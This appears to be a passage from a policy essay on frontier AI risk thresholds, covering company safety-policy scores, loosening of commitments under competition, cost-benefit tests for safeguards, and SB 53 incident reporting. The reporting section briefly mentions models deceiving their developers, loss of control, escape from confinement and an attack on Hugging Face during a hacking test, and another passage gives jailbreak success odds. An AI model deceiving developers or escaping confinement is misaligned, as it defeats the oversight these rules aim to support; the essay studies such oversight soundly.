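Stelling and colleagues scored the policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practices found across the group would score 54 percent, so companies could close much of the gap without new science. The scores measure what companies promised in writing in 2025, and some may do more or less in practice. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, which helped the Emirati company G42 write the policy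 that came third.

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) similarly find that, across the field, emerging safety practices often depart from established risk management and may even undermine it.

### Loosening under competition

Khlaaf and Myers West think companies will weaken thresholds they set for themselves. They argue that developers use a supposed arms race with China to justify putting AI into military systems that would fail ordinary safety standards. Starr, the nuclear engineer they draw on, also worked during an arms race, but he proposed a maximum risk from nuclear power of about 1 in 10,000 a year per person, based on the risks people accept in everyday life. He also thought that in a democracy, experts should only measure a risk, and society should decide whether to accept it.

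There is some evidence for their prediction. The versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies that Stelling and colleagues examined let each company consider its competitors' safeguards when judging its own. Under its policy, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer released an equally dangerous model without them. In February 2026 Anthropic also removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, though it explained the change. xAI's final policy of August 2025 left out specific capability thresholds that had appeared in its draft. By then the company had released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds.

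The reasoning in such clauses is sound for one company. If a rival's unprotected model already helps attackers, removing the safeguards from a similar model adds little risk. But Koessler and colleagues warn against counting the risk from models that competitors are only expected to release. If companies counted that risk, two of them could each drop their safeguards because each expected the other to, though neither would have acted first.

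Companies don't always loosen their rules. OpenAI, for example, limited GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities. Legislators can also loosen rules, as New York's did when they removed the prohibition on dangerous releases. Even if Khlaaf and Myers West disliked that result, they would have less reason to object to the process, since elected representatives made the decision.

### Growing into another ALARA

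The opposite worry is that modest thresholds will grow into burdens like those critics attribute to ALARA. There is little sign of this so far in the United States, where the rules mostly require a handful of rich companies to publish documents. But the radiation rules became more demanding even though the word "reasonably" stayed the same, and some features of the AI rules could allow the same thing.

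The EU code (European Commission, 2025) is the clearest example. Its signatories recognise that they will often need "at least the state of the art" in safety measures, unless they can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk with something less advanced. Developers cannot conclusively rule out a risk that nobody can measure, so a strict reading would require them to adopt each new safety technique as it appeared, whatever its benefit. The word "often" allows a milder reading. New York's regulator has broad power to make rules and could add reporting requirements.

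Fixed computing-power thresholds also cover more models as computing becomes cheaper. A developer that starts at a tenth of the threshold and doubles the computing power it uses every year will cross the threshold in a little over three years, even if its models are by then far behind the frontier.

Safety margins can also compound. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises setting thresholds with adequate margins because estimates are uncertain. One margin is sensible, but if the testers, the company and the regulator each allow for a risk ten times larger than they expect, the final rule guards against a risk a thousand times larger, although nobody chose that figure.

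### Stopping points, review dates and evidence

A stopping point chosen in advance would help against both dangers. A rule that attempts to get around a model's safeguards must succeed less than 1 percent of the time would prevent a regulator from continually asking for more and a company from quietly doing less. Stelling and colleagues found no company that had set such a figure. A limit on the chance of success after many attempts would be better, because an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts at 1 percent each has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

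The British test of gross disproportion could limit spending on safeguards. Suppose a safeguard lowers the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people by one in a million. It prevents ten expected deaths a year, worth about $100 million at the usual value of $10 million per life. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the developer must buy the safeguard at any price up to $300 million a year and may refuse it above that. People could still dispute the estimated reduction in risk, but they would at least be disputing a specific number.

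SB 53 already requires regular reviews. Companies must review their plans every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, which makes it harder to weaken a plan quietly. California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of the models and companies covered. Updates could keep the computing threshold from covering more and more ordinary models. But the required review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, so the 50-death threshold in that definition could stay in place for decades without anyone having to defend it. British nuclear regulators have also revised their principles from time to time, and ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) is a new edition issued for consultation.

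A review achieves little unless people have already agreed on what evidence would change the rule. Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence, for reasons already given. Tests and near misses are more useful. A regulator could commit to raising an ability threshold if repeated trials showed that models at that level gave novices no real help, and to lowering it or requiring stronger confinement if a released model turned out to have a dangerous ability that tests had missed.

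The reporting rules collect too little of this evidence. Under SB 53, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and took place during a test of hacking skills, so OpenAI could plausibly argue that it had no duty to report a similar attack. If developers have to report only disasters, regulators will learn about a weakness after it has hurt people. Lowering the threshold to cover escapes from confinement would be a small burden on developers, and the reports could justify either relaxing or tightening the rules.

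### Harms that stay below the line

A threshold for catastrophe doesn't cover most of the harm that AI is doing now. In the earlier example, a chatbot with 1.2 billion users causes 1,200 deaths a year by suicide. That is 24 times the number in California's definition of catastrophic risk, but the deaths don't qualify because each is a separate incident. Unfair hiring systems also fall below the threshold, however many people they reject. Raman and colleagues criticise company policies for focusing on dangerous abilities and leaving out large-scale discrimination and slow damage to democracy.

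Adding these harms to the list of catastrophes would be a poor solution, because the hospital's small model can give a patient the wrong dose as easily as a frontier model can. An exposure rule suits them better, provided that it puts a price on harm. Developers of widely used models would measure how often their products do harm, then make any improvement that costs less than the harm it prevents. At $10 million per death, a change to the chatbot that prevented a tenth of the suicides would be worth up to $1.2 billion a year. The developer should make the change if it costs $50 million and could reasonably refuse if it costs $5 billion. The NRC's price per person-rem is supposed to work this way for radiation, and the method should work better for chatbots, because their effects are easier to measure.

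Harms that accumulate need a third kind of rule, because each small step would look acceptable until the total harm was ruinous. Governments could track the totals directly, such as workers' share of national income, and decide in advance how large a fall would lead them to act. They would have to set that threshold while workers still had enough influence to insist on it.
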